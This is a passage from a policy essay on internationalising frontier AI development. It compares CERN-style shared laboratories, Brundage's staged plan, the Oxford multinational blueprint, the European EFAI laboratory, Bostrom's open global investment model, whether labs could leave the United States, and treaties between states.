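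Hassabis's later proposals are more practical. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. He did not mention CERN. In talks with other lab leaders, he compared the body's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). He may still want a shared laboratory, but the United States could set up a standards body without waiting for China.

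### Brundage's gradual version

Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, gives a fuller account of how countries and companies might get to a shared project. They would work together in four overlapping stages:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to resist even the most capable thieves.
2. Do safety research together, test one another's models, and agree on how much risk to accept.
3. Combine computing power and staff to develop AI well beyond human level.
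4. Share the benefits, for example through remote access or weaker versions that people can run themselves.

Security would come first, because spies could otherwise steal whatever the partners pooled. The United States would ideally lead from the start, joined by its Five Eyes allies and the main chipmaking countries, and eventually by all other countries, including China. The partners could commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a rival might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. They could also sign agreements that take effect only once enough others have joined.

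This makes the plan much easier to start than MAGIC, because it doesn't require a ban on the first day. But if the partners stop at 3%, the companies will keep racing with the other 97%. Brundage also expects AI to advance faster in the third stage, which he calls the most dangerous if done carelessly. A failed attempt could therefore bring superintelligence sooner without giving anyone much more control over it.

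Brundage acknowledges that companies might need special permission under competition law to work together so closely, and that the project could turn into a slow bureaucracy. A member with a secret AI programme could also vote to delay the shared one while its own caught up. He is most unsure about military uses. He defines the project as civilian but wonders whether it should include defensive military work, which would make it much less like CERN.

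Another difficulty is that China might stay out. In that case, Brundage hopes the project would absorb ideas from around the world while leaking few of its own, perhaps by giving each researcher access to only some of its secrets. He also wants the project to be open enough for outsiders to trust it, and he recognises that too many internal barriers could prevent this. CERN rarely has to choose between secrecy and openness, because it isn't harmed when rival physicists learn its results.

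### Would a laboratory distract from inspection?

Some people who want strict international control of AI think a CERN for AI would waste time and political attention. They argue that a new public laboratory would start far behind the leading companies and do little to make those companies safer. They think merging the companies into one project and pausing everyone else might make a real difference, but they don't expect that to happen. They see a greater need for enforcement than for research, so they want governments to agree on limits that no developer may cross and then create an agency to check compliance.

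Chatham House raises the related worry that work on technical fixes could draw attention away from regulation and public accountability. It adds that safety researchers who left for a new institution might learn less about dangers inside the leading companies.

But it also argues that a shared laboratory could complement regulators. Companies may invest too little in safety tests and auditing tools that everyone can use, so a public laboratory could develop them. The laboratory might also persuade companies to let outside researchers examine their models. Brundage would add that, besides inspection, developers need time, which a large lead could give them. Hausenloy and colleagues also think an auditing agency could work alongside MAGIC.

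These replies work well for a laboratory that studies safety, which would cost far less than a frontier one and could help inspectors. They work less well for MAGIC, because its monopoly would depend on finding secret training runs. Governments would need a good inspection system before they could rely on MAGIC, so the critics seem right that inspection should come first. However, if inspectors halted frontier development, governments would eventually have to decide whether anyone could restart it, and a shared laboratory might then be easier to accept than one country's companies.

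### Who would control the only laboratory?

A global monopoly would solve part of the problem of concentrated power. No single government could lawfully use AGI to dominate the others, or cut off foreigners as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. A would-be dictator might need accomplices from several countries.

MAGIC would have more kinds of power than any AI company has today. It would build the most advanced systems, decide how much computing everyone else could use, certify national regulators and maintain the kill switch. If a small group took control of it, nobody outside would have comparable AI to resist with. The group could lower the limit on training to weaken potential rivals and present this as a safety measure.

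Control of the laboratory would depend heavily on its voting rule. If every country joined and each had one vote, as CERN's members do, states with less than a tenth of the world's people could form a majority. The United States and China would each have the same say as Malta, and neither would be likely to accept that. If votes depended on money or computing power, the United States could dominate the laboratory, as it would under MacAskill's plan. Giving several large countries a veto would protect them from one another, but it could stop the laboratory from acting in an emergency.

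Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one project while spreading out decision-making power. The public would help set rules for how the AI behaves, more people would have to approve the riskiest decisions, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He points out that CERN already combines central facilities with shared control, and that governments require electricity monopolies to serve everyone. But a government can enforce that requirement by sending the police into an electricity company, while the staff of a laboratory with superintelligence could ignore a citizens' panel unless someone else could physically stop them.

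A researcher who fell out with MAGIC would also have no other frontier laboratory to join. When Yao Shunyu objected to Anthropic's statements about China, he could move to Google DeepMind. A country excluded from MAGIC would have no alternative either. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Losing access to the world's only AGI would be a far harsher punishment, so members would need to agree in advance on who could impose it and how a country could appeal.

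## Could countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together?

Other countries could probably build frontier AI together, but it might cost around $125 billion a year, and no group of governments has offered anything close to that. Countries such as Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have the money and many excellent researchers, but they lack chips and a company at the frontier. The main joint laboratory so far, which seven European states launched in December 2026, has a little over €1 billion in resources and will mostly do research that companies neglect.

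### The Oxford blueprint

In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al.), which makes a detailed case for a joint project. Its 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper addresses "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone, though it doesn't list them. Its main comparison uses the G7 without the United States, and the data centres it describes are all in Europe, but its authors also include a South Korean professor and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

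Supporters of a shared project think countries other than the United States and China face risks whether or not they use foreign AI. An American or Chinese supplier can cut them off, copy their data or raise its prices, but without foreign AI their economies and armies may fall behind. A shared project could avoid both problems because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many countries use it. The cost of answering users' questions does grow with use, but each country could pay for its own users.

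Abecassis and colleagues projected the price of the hardware from the costs of xAI's Grok models:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

These figures cover only one training run or one cluster, and a lab that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for experiments, failed runs and the next model. The blueprint warns that the figures are unreliable, and other forecasts are much higher. Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If cluster costs kept growing at the blueprint's rate of 1.9 times a year, the leading cluster of 2030 would cost about $74 billion, whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast more than $1 trillion. A coalition of rich countries could afford $74 billion but would struggle to pay $1 trillion.

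Computing power is a bigger problem today than money. In data from October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The European Union planned five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. They would help a lot only if the host countries reserved much of the capacity for one project.

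The blueprint's technical strategy is to avoid competing on scale. Members would share pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. They would then adapt the resulting model for different uses. Most researchers would work at a few central sites, while the computing could be spread across several countries. The researchers would run many small experiments and a few large training projects, looking for better methods of reasoning and more reliable models. The blueprint suggests that reliability could win customers in industries that do not yet trust AI with important work.

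This strategy is sensible for a poorer competitor, but risky. The coalition will stay behind if progress continues to depend on scale, and even if the coalition discovers a better method, American labs may copy it and run it on far more chips. The authors cite DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that did well with less money, but concede that both performed below the frontier. DeepSeek may also be a poor guide to what a law-abiding coalition could do, since Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' progress partly to smuggled chips and to copying American models' answers.

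### Who are the 87 researchers?

According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. Researchers who meet only one of these conditions are included. The 100 are the most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

The 87 are the researchers who either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. An Indian who has spent 30 years at Stanford counts, as do a British researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco and an American who works in Toronto. The other 13 come from the United States or China and also work in one of the two. The blueprint doesn't give the number who already work outside both countries. The "rest of the world" also includes countries such as Russia and Iran, which a coalition of democracies would be unlikely to invite.

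Citations are a rough measure because they build up over decades, which favours senior academics over the engineers who know how to train current models.

Abecassis and colleagues hope the coalition could "call home" many of these people with good salaries, powerful computers and a mission they believe in. The evidence from China is mixed. Only ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced had returned to China by 2025, but one of those ten founded Moonshot. A coalition might need only a few dozen of the right people, and counting well-known researchers doesn't show whether it could recruit them.

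### The European CERN for AI

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does for physics. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued for such a body in *CERN for AI*, a report for a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. They pointed out that the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

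*Building CERN for AI*, a plan published in early 2025 by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes an AI laboratory funded by the EU, national governments and companies. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It could later earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computers, but it would still need more public money because AI chips last only about four years.

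The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU sets up with public and private partners under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Setting one up would be much faster than negotiating a new treaty. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs the shared supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also set its own salaries, which matters when American companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. But a new one could still struggle to recruit, as EuroHPC did when it missed its 2023 recruitment target and ended up with only 36 staff.

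The founding members would be the EU, its partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive research. National representatives would decide strategy, companies would only advise, and the director would run the laboratory day to day.

The laboratory would publish its early models. As later models became more dangerous, it would license the weights to trusted companies, and eventually it might only let customers send questions to models on its own servers. Countries outside the project would then depend on Europe much as Europe now depends on the United States.

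The Commission has not built this laboratory. It has described other programmes as like a CERN for AI, mainly the gigafactories and a set of research grants called AI for Science. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". (Holger Hoos also co-wrote the blueprint.) They list what they think made CERN work, including a treaty, secure long-term funding, independence from the Commission and from industry, and a single place where scientists from many countries meet. They find none of the CERN model in the Commission's programmes.

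They are right that several data centres and some grants do not make a laboratory. But their standard would also rule out much of the think tank's plan, which uses EU law instead of a treaty and takes money from companies. An institution as independent as CERN would probably take years to create, and by then it might be too far behind the leading labs to catch up.

The Commission's newer scheme, RAISE, invites companies and charities to give scientists access to models, computers and data. The first contributors include Nvidia and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Scientists may find the access very useful, but it does little to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

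### What governments did after the June order

The US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 without intending to hurt its allies. In *The Moonshot*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026) wrote that the government had barely considered them. This worried him because allies can't negotiate over a decision that has nothing to do with them.

European leaders have since talked more about dependence. At a conference in Paris in December, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where its dependence was most dangerous, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Her comment about restrictions fits the June order, though she did not name it there.

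It is hard to tell how much the order changed what governments fund, because several projects were already under way. Britain had set up a £500 million state-backed AI investment fund in April, according to ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*. Nineteen EU countries have designed a joint project that would let them subsidise AI companies under the EU's state-aid rules. Eleven of them planned to start sending their parts to the European Commission for review in September, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*, but the Commission had been helping with such projects since 2025.

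Diplomacy picked up in the autumn. Hogg (2026), in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted an alliance with Germany at a conference in September. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI*, wrote that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, also seemed to be seeking a way around American dominance when he visited Europe that month. Before a Canada–EU summit in Montreal, Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a "Middle Power Charter" modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wanted it to cover AI as well. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help bring middle powers together. A charter or an alliance could lead to a joint model, but would not itself provide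 the money to build one.

The most concrete step came on 2 December, when France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). A consortium of the member states will own its non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the first phase should bring in more than €1 billion in resources, not all in cash. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

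The seven governments are also considering whether to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all the time. If the chips were H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a year's allowance would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations; newer chips would do more. With H100s, the laboratory could train one model just above the threshold in California's law, but it would have almost nothing left for experiments.

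EFAI may not want to train such a model anyway. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a venture in "sovereign AI research". Its announced subjects are simulation, new training methods, tools for science, and models that predict how physical scenes change, although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it will work on frontier models. This agenda is close to the advice in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* to bet on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots. Such research could help European factories even if it doesn't produce AGI.

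### How large is the gap?

In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 on its Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. The company revised the index in September, so the 20-point gap is exact only if both scores come from the same version, and it doesn't convert neatly into a lead in months. The size of training runs is another sign of the gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that, on outside estimates up to July 2026, neither Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model with as many as 10²⁶ operations.

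Leicht has estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build its own frontier models, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with him.

| Plan or investment | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, private contributions | €800 million over five years | €160 million |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–12 billion |
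| Leicht's joint frontier project | about $500 billion over four years | $125 billion |
| Microsoft's planned infrastructure spending, 2025 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| US companies' expected AI infrastructure spending, 2025 | over $300 billion | over $300 billion |

American spending has risen since 2025, so the table understates the current gap. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Europeans, because a coalition would need to match one leading company, not the whole American industry, and much of the American money pays for computers that serve customers. Even so, the European CERN for AI would have had about a seventh of Microsoft's 2025 budget, and American companies were expected to spend the equivalent of EFAI's entire first-phase budget in less than a day and a half.

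Leicht's sum is only about half a percent of the combined yearly output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Governments could pay that if voters and ministers thought their countries' independence was at stake, but they would have to pay for years before they knew whether the project had worked.

A group of experts that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). The EU had about 5% in late 2025. If world capacity rose tenfold, the EU would need 30 times what it had to reach 15%. The experts worked without funding from companies or governments, according to *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), so the target is a recommendation that nobody has promised to fund.

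### Would the coalition hold together?

Leicht used to be sceptical of a joint frontier project and partly still is. He had argued that governments outside the United States and China overestimate what they can do. In his view, they cannot bind Washington with international agreements, the EU's AI law has faltered, and they would do better to govern how people use AI than how companies build it. After the June order, he wrote that sceptics like him had dismissed a joint project "too readily". He offers his essay both as a plan and as a possible proof that the plan is absurd. Reed writes in the introduction simply that Leicht wants these countries to build frontier AI, which makes Leicht sound more certain than he is.

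Leicht's main worry is American pressure. He thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea have a lot to offer, but they rely on the United States for their security and might not dare to join. The United States could also draw members away one at a time, for example by offering Britain new data centres and an exemption from export controls, which a British government would find hard to refuse. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computers at the start, in a way that is hard to undo. This would make the coalition stronger, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

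The United States could also stop selling chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the project would need American chips at first, so it would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. This would still be an improvement, because the June order stopped people using a model within hours, while chips already in a European data centre would keep working. An embargo would do more harm each year as the chips aged and frontier AI advanced, but the coalition would have some time to respond. It would not have that time if it rented the chips from an American cloud company, which is why Abecassis and colleagues want members to own them.

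A successful coalition would also add another competitor to the race. The blueprint suggests that this could improve standards, because researchers who care about safety could leave companies that don't. I think the effect depends on how close the coalition gets to the leading labs. A laboratory two years behind OpenAI would put little pressure on anyone, while one only a few months behind could make every lab more afraid to slow down. The coalition would feel the same pressure, because if it stopped for a year to make its models safer, its members would have to buy American AI again or do without.

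Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if a coalition stayed four months behind the Americans and released all its models openly, terrorists and hostile states would get each dangerous new ability four months after its invention. American companies would also have only four months to sell a new model before a free one undercut it. He doubted that Washington would tolerate this.

### Build, buy or bargain

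Buying access is the cheapest option, and most countries already do it. But a contract with an American lab can't override an order from the American government. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access in June although they had done nothing wrong. A secure deal would need a promise from the American government, which a later president could break.

A country can make such a promise more valuable to the other side by becoming useful. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American labs want partnerships with established foreign industries, which can offer the labs finance, data and a place in supply chains. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can offer such partnerships fairly easily. Other countries would have to work out what they can offer.

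They could also bargain as a group. Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that allies pool their control over parts of the AI supply chain and use it to demand access to frontier models before trying to build their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Bargaining costs far less than $500 billion and uses strengths these countries already have.

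Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines has two weaknesses as a bargaining tool. A refusal to sell would work slowly, because American labs could keep using the chips they had. The burden would also fall mainly on a few countries, especially the Netherlands, which would lose sales and face American anger while the rest of the group shared the benefit. The partners would have to agree in advance to compensate the Dutch. Leicht doubts more generally that any economic interest reliably restrains the current American administration, and if he is right, a bargain would be no safer than a purchase.

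Open models are a fourth option, and for many businesses a slightly older model is good enough. The nonprofit AI Alliance wants institutions around the world to train a shared open model together, without handing over their data, and then adapt it for their own languages and laws. The blueprint predicts that open models will fall further behind because governments will stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. It puts today's gap at three months in one place and more than six in another. The difference matters because few governments would spend $500 billion to avoid being three months behind.

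For most of these countries, the best course for now is probably to buy access, bargain together for better terms, and build their own data centres. The data centres would be useful whatever happened next, and a coalition that could plausibly train its own model would also get better terms from American suppliers. But Leicht expects the cost of a frontier project to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so a government that waits for a second cut-off before committing may no longer be able to afford to build.

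## Could foreign shareholders or relocation make AGI companies international?

Foreign shareholders could receive more of the profits from AGI, but they would gain little control over it. Moving a lab abroad would put it under a different government, but the United States could probably block the move. Both ideas leave AGI with private companies, so they avoid the cost and delay of setting up an international laboratory.

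### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the main shareholding proposal. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. The host would also promise not to nationalise the companies, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom points out that this is close to how AI development already works. He isn't strongly committed to the model, but wanted people to be able to compare it with more radical plans.

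Bostrom's main example is a listed American company, "AGI Corp". He would let foreign governments and their citizens invest, including those of rival powers, perhaps up to 20% per country. The board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of overseeing the company. Charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would ideally own a significant part.

An AGI company could give some shares more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Founders could also get class C shares. If they held 1% of all shares, all in class C, and everyone else held class A, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but his model doesn't require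 it.

He doesn't take a side on whether there should be one company or several. A single company might get subsidies and permission to buy its competitors, and could then pause for safety work without a rival overtaking it. Having several companies, which is closer to today's situation, would keep prices down and let investors buy shares in all of them, but each company would be afraid to slow down.

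The host country need not be the United States. One reader objected that investors would have weaker legal protection in China. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company would fit his model only if foreign investors could rely on their rights, so the problem makes a Chinese version less likely rather than less desirable. That is a fair answer, but it limits the model to countries whose governments are willing to restrain themselves.

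### How does it compare with the other models?

Bostrom compares his model with a national project like the Manhattan Project, a joint laboratory like CERN, and a consortium of states like Intelsat:

| | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | One government | Member governments | Member governments | Mostly private investors, plus existing state funds |
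| Who has a stake | One country | Member states | Member states, roughly in proportion to their contributions | Anyone with money to invest |
| Setting it up | New state project | New organisation, probably slow | Treaty, probably slow | Uses existing companies and laws |
| Foreigners' legal protection | None as owners | International agreement | International agreement | Property rights |
| Appeal to today's AI companies | Low | Low | Limited, mainly contract work | High |

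He sees some advantages in the other models. A CERN-style laboratory could be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers, though he thinks staff from all over the world would make it very hard to keep secrets. An Intelsat-style consortium might seem more legitimate than a company, and its foreign members might avoid American tax. All four models would need a separate ban on rival projects to end competition.

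Bostrom argues that a private company adds a second check that a national project lacks, because either the company or the government could stop a dangerous release. He also hopes that rivals who could invest in AGI would feel less need to race or sabotage it, but admits that shares are "certainly not enough" to make them give up their own projects today.

Bostrom's argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own AGI equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92.

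The outcome in his model is therefore slightly more equal, but only if people own AGI companies as widely as they own shares in general, which is unlikely. Anthropic's seven founders have a stake worth roughly $140 billion at the price of its November share offering, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The public bought $81 billion of shares in that offering.

Bostrom also thinks American law protects property better than it protects promises to other countries. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but the McMahon Act of 1946 cut Britain off. If a later act of Congress conflicts with a treaty, American courts follow the act, even if the Senate ratified the treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign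 shareholders can sue for it.

Compensation is much less useful to a country that wants influence over AGI than to one that wants money. In one of Bostrom's own examples, the US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million in 1980, but they have refused it because they want the land.

A government can also restrict a company without taking anyone's shares, as one did with Anthropic in June 2026. Bostrom would let the host country block unsafe products and even halt development. Officials could use the same powers to pressure a company into doing what they wanted, and it would be hard to write a promise that ruled out such pressure but still allowed the safety measures.

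The model's biggest advantage is that it could be set up quickly, because the companies, stock exchanges and property laws already exist. Governments could add a treaty later. If AGI is only two or three years away, a weaker arrangement that is ready may be better than a fairer one that would take too long. But Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so the company might need regular meetings with senior officials, or government representatives on its premises. In the American version these would be American officials, and their influence would grow just when foreigners had the most at stake. He intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

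### What would 2% of the shares get a country?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's 10 million people own 2% of AGI Corp, which makes a pre-tax profit of $500 billion a year. AGI Corp pays $100 billion in tax to the US government, reinvests $200 billion and pays $200 billion in dividends. The country's investors receive $4 billion, an average of $400 per person, though most of it goes to the minority who own shares. The US government owns no shares but receives 25 times as much as these investors.

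If AGI Corp had Anthropic's voting rules, the 2% stake would carry about 1% of the votes on general matters. The board and managers, not shareholders, normally decide when to release a model and who may use it.

Suppose the US government bars foreigners from the newest model. The country's investors still own 2%, but its hospitals and businesses lose access. If the ban also halves the company's dividends, the investors' income falls to $2 billion. Shares protect the country reasonably well if AGI companies become very rich, but badly if the companies' home government turns hostile.

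### People without shares, and other objections

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under a purely American project. Their governments, pension funds or charities could invest for them, but a 1% stake in Anthropic cost about $15 billion at the offering price, which few poor governments could spare.

People without shares might still gain from cheaper products, taxes on AGI profits, foreign aid or private generosity. Bostrom imagines an investor who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough to give everyone alive ten solar systems. One reader objected to giving a chief executive or president the universe and hoping for "scraps". Bostrom accepts that his scenario may never happen and may not seem realistic enough to reassure anyone, which is partly why he wants people to own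 shares.

Another reader, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the plan would legitimise enormous fortunes for people who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains. Governments could still tax them more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

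Some readers thought Bostrom had mostly described the status quo, in which insiders can use an AI company for their own ends. He answered that government officials also abuse their positions, and that the choice between a company and a government project may depend on how much one trusts the particular people in charge. This is a reasonable reply to someone who would prefer a Manhattan Project, but it doesn't help people abroad, who chose neither the executives nor the officials. Bostrom accepts that the model also has little to offer anyone who thinks AGI should not be built at all.

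### Who can buy shares in the labs?

As of December 2026, foreigners can buy shares in Anthropic on the stock market, but not in OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November, after the company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Investors abroad can buy the shares if their broker trades American stocks and no restriction applies to the investor, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). British savers could apply for shares before the listing through a separate retail offer.

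Anthropic's IPO covered only about 5% of the company, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times the shares available, with strong demand from London and Tokyo, but that existing backers got priority. Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is unclear how much of Anthropic foreigners now own.

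Outside shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders, even if they all voted together. The founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This arrangement starts to wind down if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as also letting the founders and other employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Anthropic has moved closer to Bostrom's model by sharing its profits, but not by giving outside shareholders control.

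A large foreign investor might face further limits. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government body, can block a controlling stake and sometimes a significant minority one, or restrict an investor's votes and access to information. Since 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve businesses that are more than half owned by companies in China, Russia and some other countries, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. That rule concerns customers, so a Chinese firm might be able to own a few Anthropic shares but be unable to use Claude.

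OpenAI could seek a listing as early as 2027, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Until then, large foreign funds may be able to buy shares privately, and ordinary investors can invest indirectly by buying shares in companies that own part of it. Alphabet and Meta are already listed, but insiders control both.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could again take action like the June order (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Amazon and Google were already major investors in June, but their stakes did not prevent the order.

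### Could a lab leave the United States?

A company might want to leave the US because of political retaliation, strict regulation or a decline in American democracy. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape US control. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop this without asking Congress.

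Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, and taking a company's own chips abroad counts as an export even without a sale. The legal doubts about the June order would do little to help a company relocate its chips, because they mainly concerned access to models over the internet, and shipping chips is an ordinary physical export.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions involving a foreign interest if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects that losing frontier AI to another country would count as such a threat, and thinks the president could use the law to stop transfers of money and model weights. Executives who broke either set of rules could go to prison.

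A secret move would be nearly impossible. Smugglers often carry a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier lab would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply much of the labs' computing, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. If a lab abandoned its chips and tried to buy new ones abroad, Washington could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied it. Major international banks also do business in the United States, which exposes them to similar pressure, so the lab might struggle to pay salaries.

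Individual researchers could still leave. Redwood Research doubts that they would remember enough to compete with the labs they left, but this is the weakest part of its argument. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that a small group who had left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. They quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but a group that had fled the United States might find money and chips much harder to get.

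No frontier lab has tried to leave the United States, so we can only guess how the government would respond. Recent administrations have sometimes allowed more exports of AI chips, but Redwood Research gives good reasons to expect them to be less tolerant of a company leaving. Chip sales earn money for American businesses and officials can stop them later, whereas forcing a company to return would be hard. Blocking a departure would also be easier than nationalising the company, which would probably need Congress's consent, so the government could keep a lab in the country long before owning it.

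An office in London or Zurich gives an American lab little independence, because the US government can still cut off that office's access to models and computing power. A company could gradually move jobs and data centres abroad, though Redwood Research expects the government to object to that too.

Threatening to leave also gives AI companies little bargaining power, although they have used the threat against regulation before. They could more credibly threaten to open their next research office abroad, at least while officials see such offices as normal expansion.

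The same powers weaken Bostrom's protections against seizure. He suggests keeping some data centres and model weights outside the United States, and giving several countries digital keys so that American data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. But an American company would need Washington's permission to move the chips and weights abroad or to give foreign governments a way to shut down its data centres. A president might agree in order to attract foreign investment, but would have less reason to as AGI came closer.

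## Could agreements between states replace a shared laboratory?

Agreements between states could provide much of the safety that people want from a shared laboratory. Governments could limit what every developer may train, and send inspectors to check, without owning a laboratory. But limiting AGI would not give anyone a share of it, and the most detailed draft treaty would leave the main decisions to the United States and China. By the end of November 2026, those two governments had agreed only on talks, a channel for reporting AI accidents, and an unwritten understanding about military AI.

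### Setting rules and sharing access

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, list eight things that international bodies could do. Four concern research and the spread of technology: doing safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries to apply them, checking compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups these jobs into four possible institutions:

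| Institution | Main job | Similar body | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts know about risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
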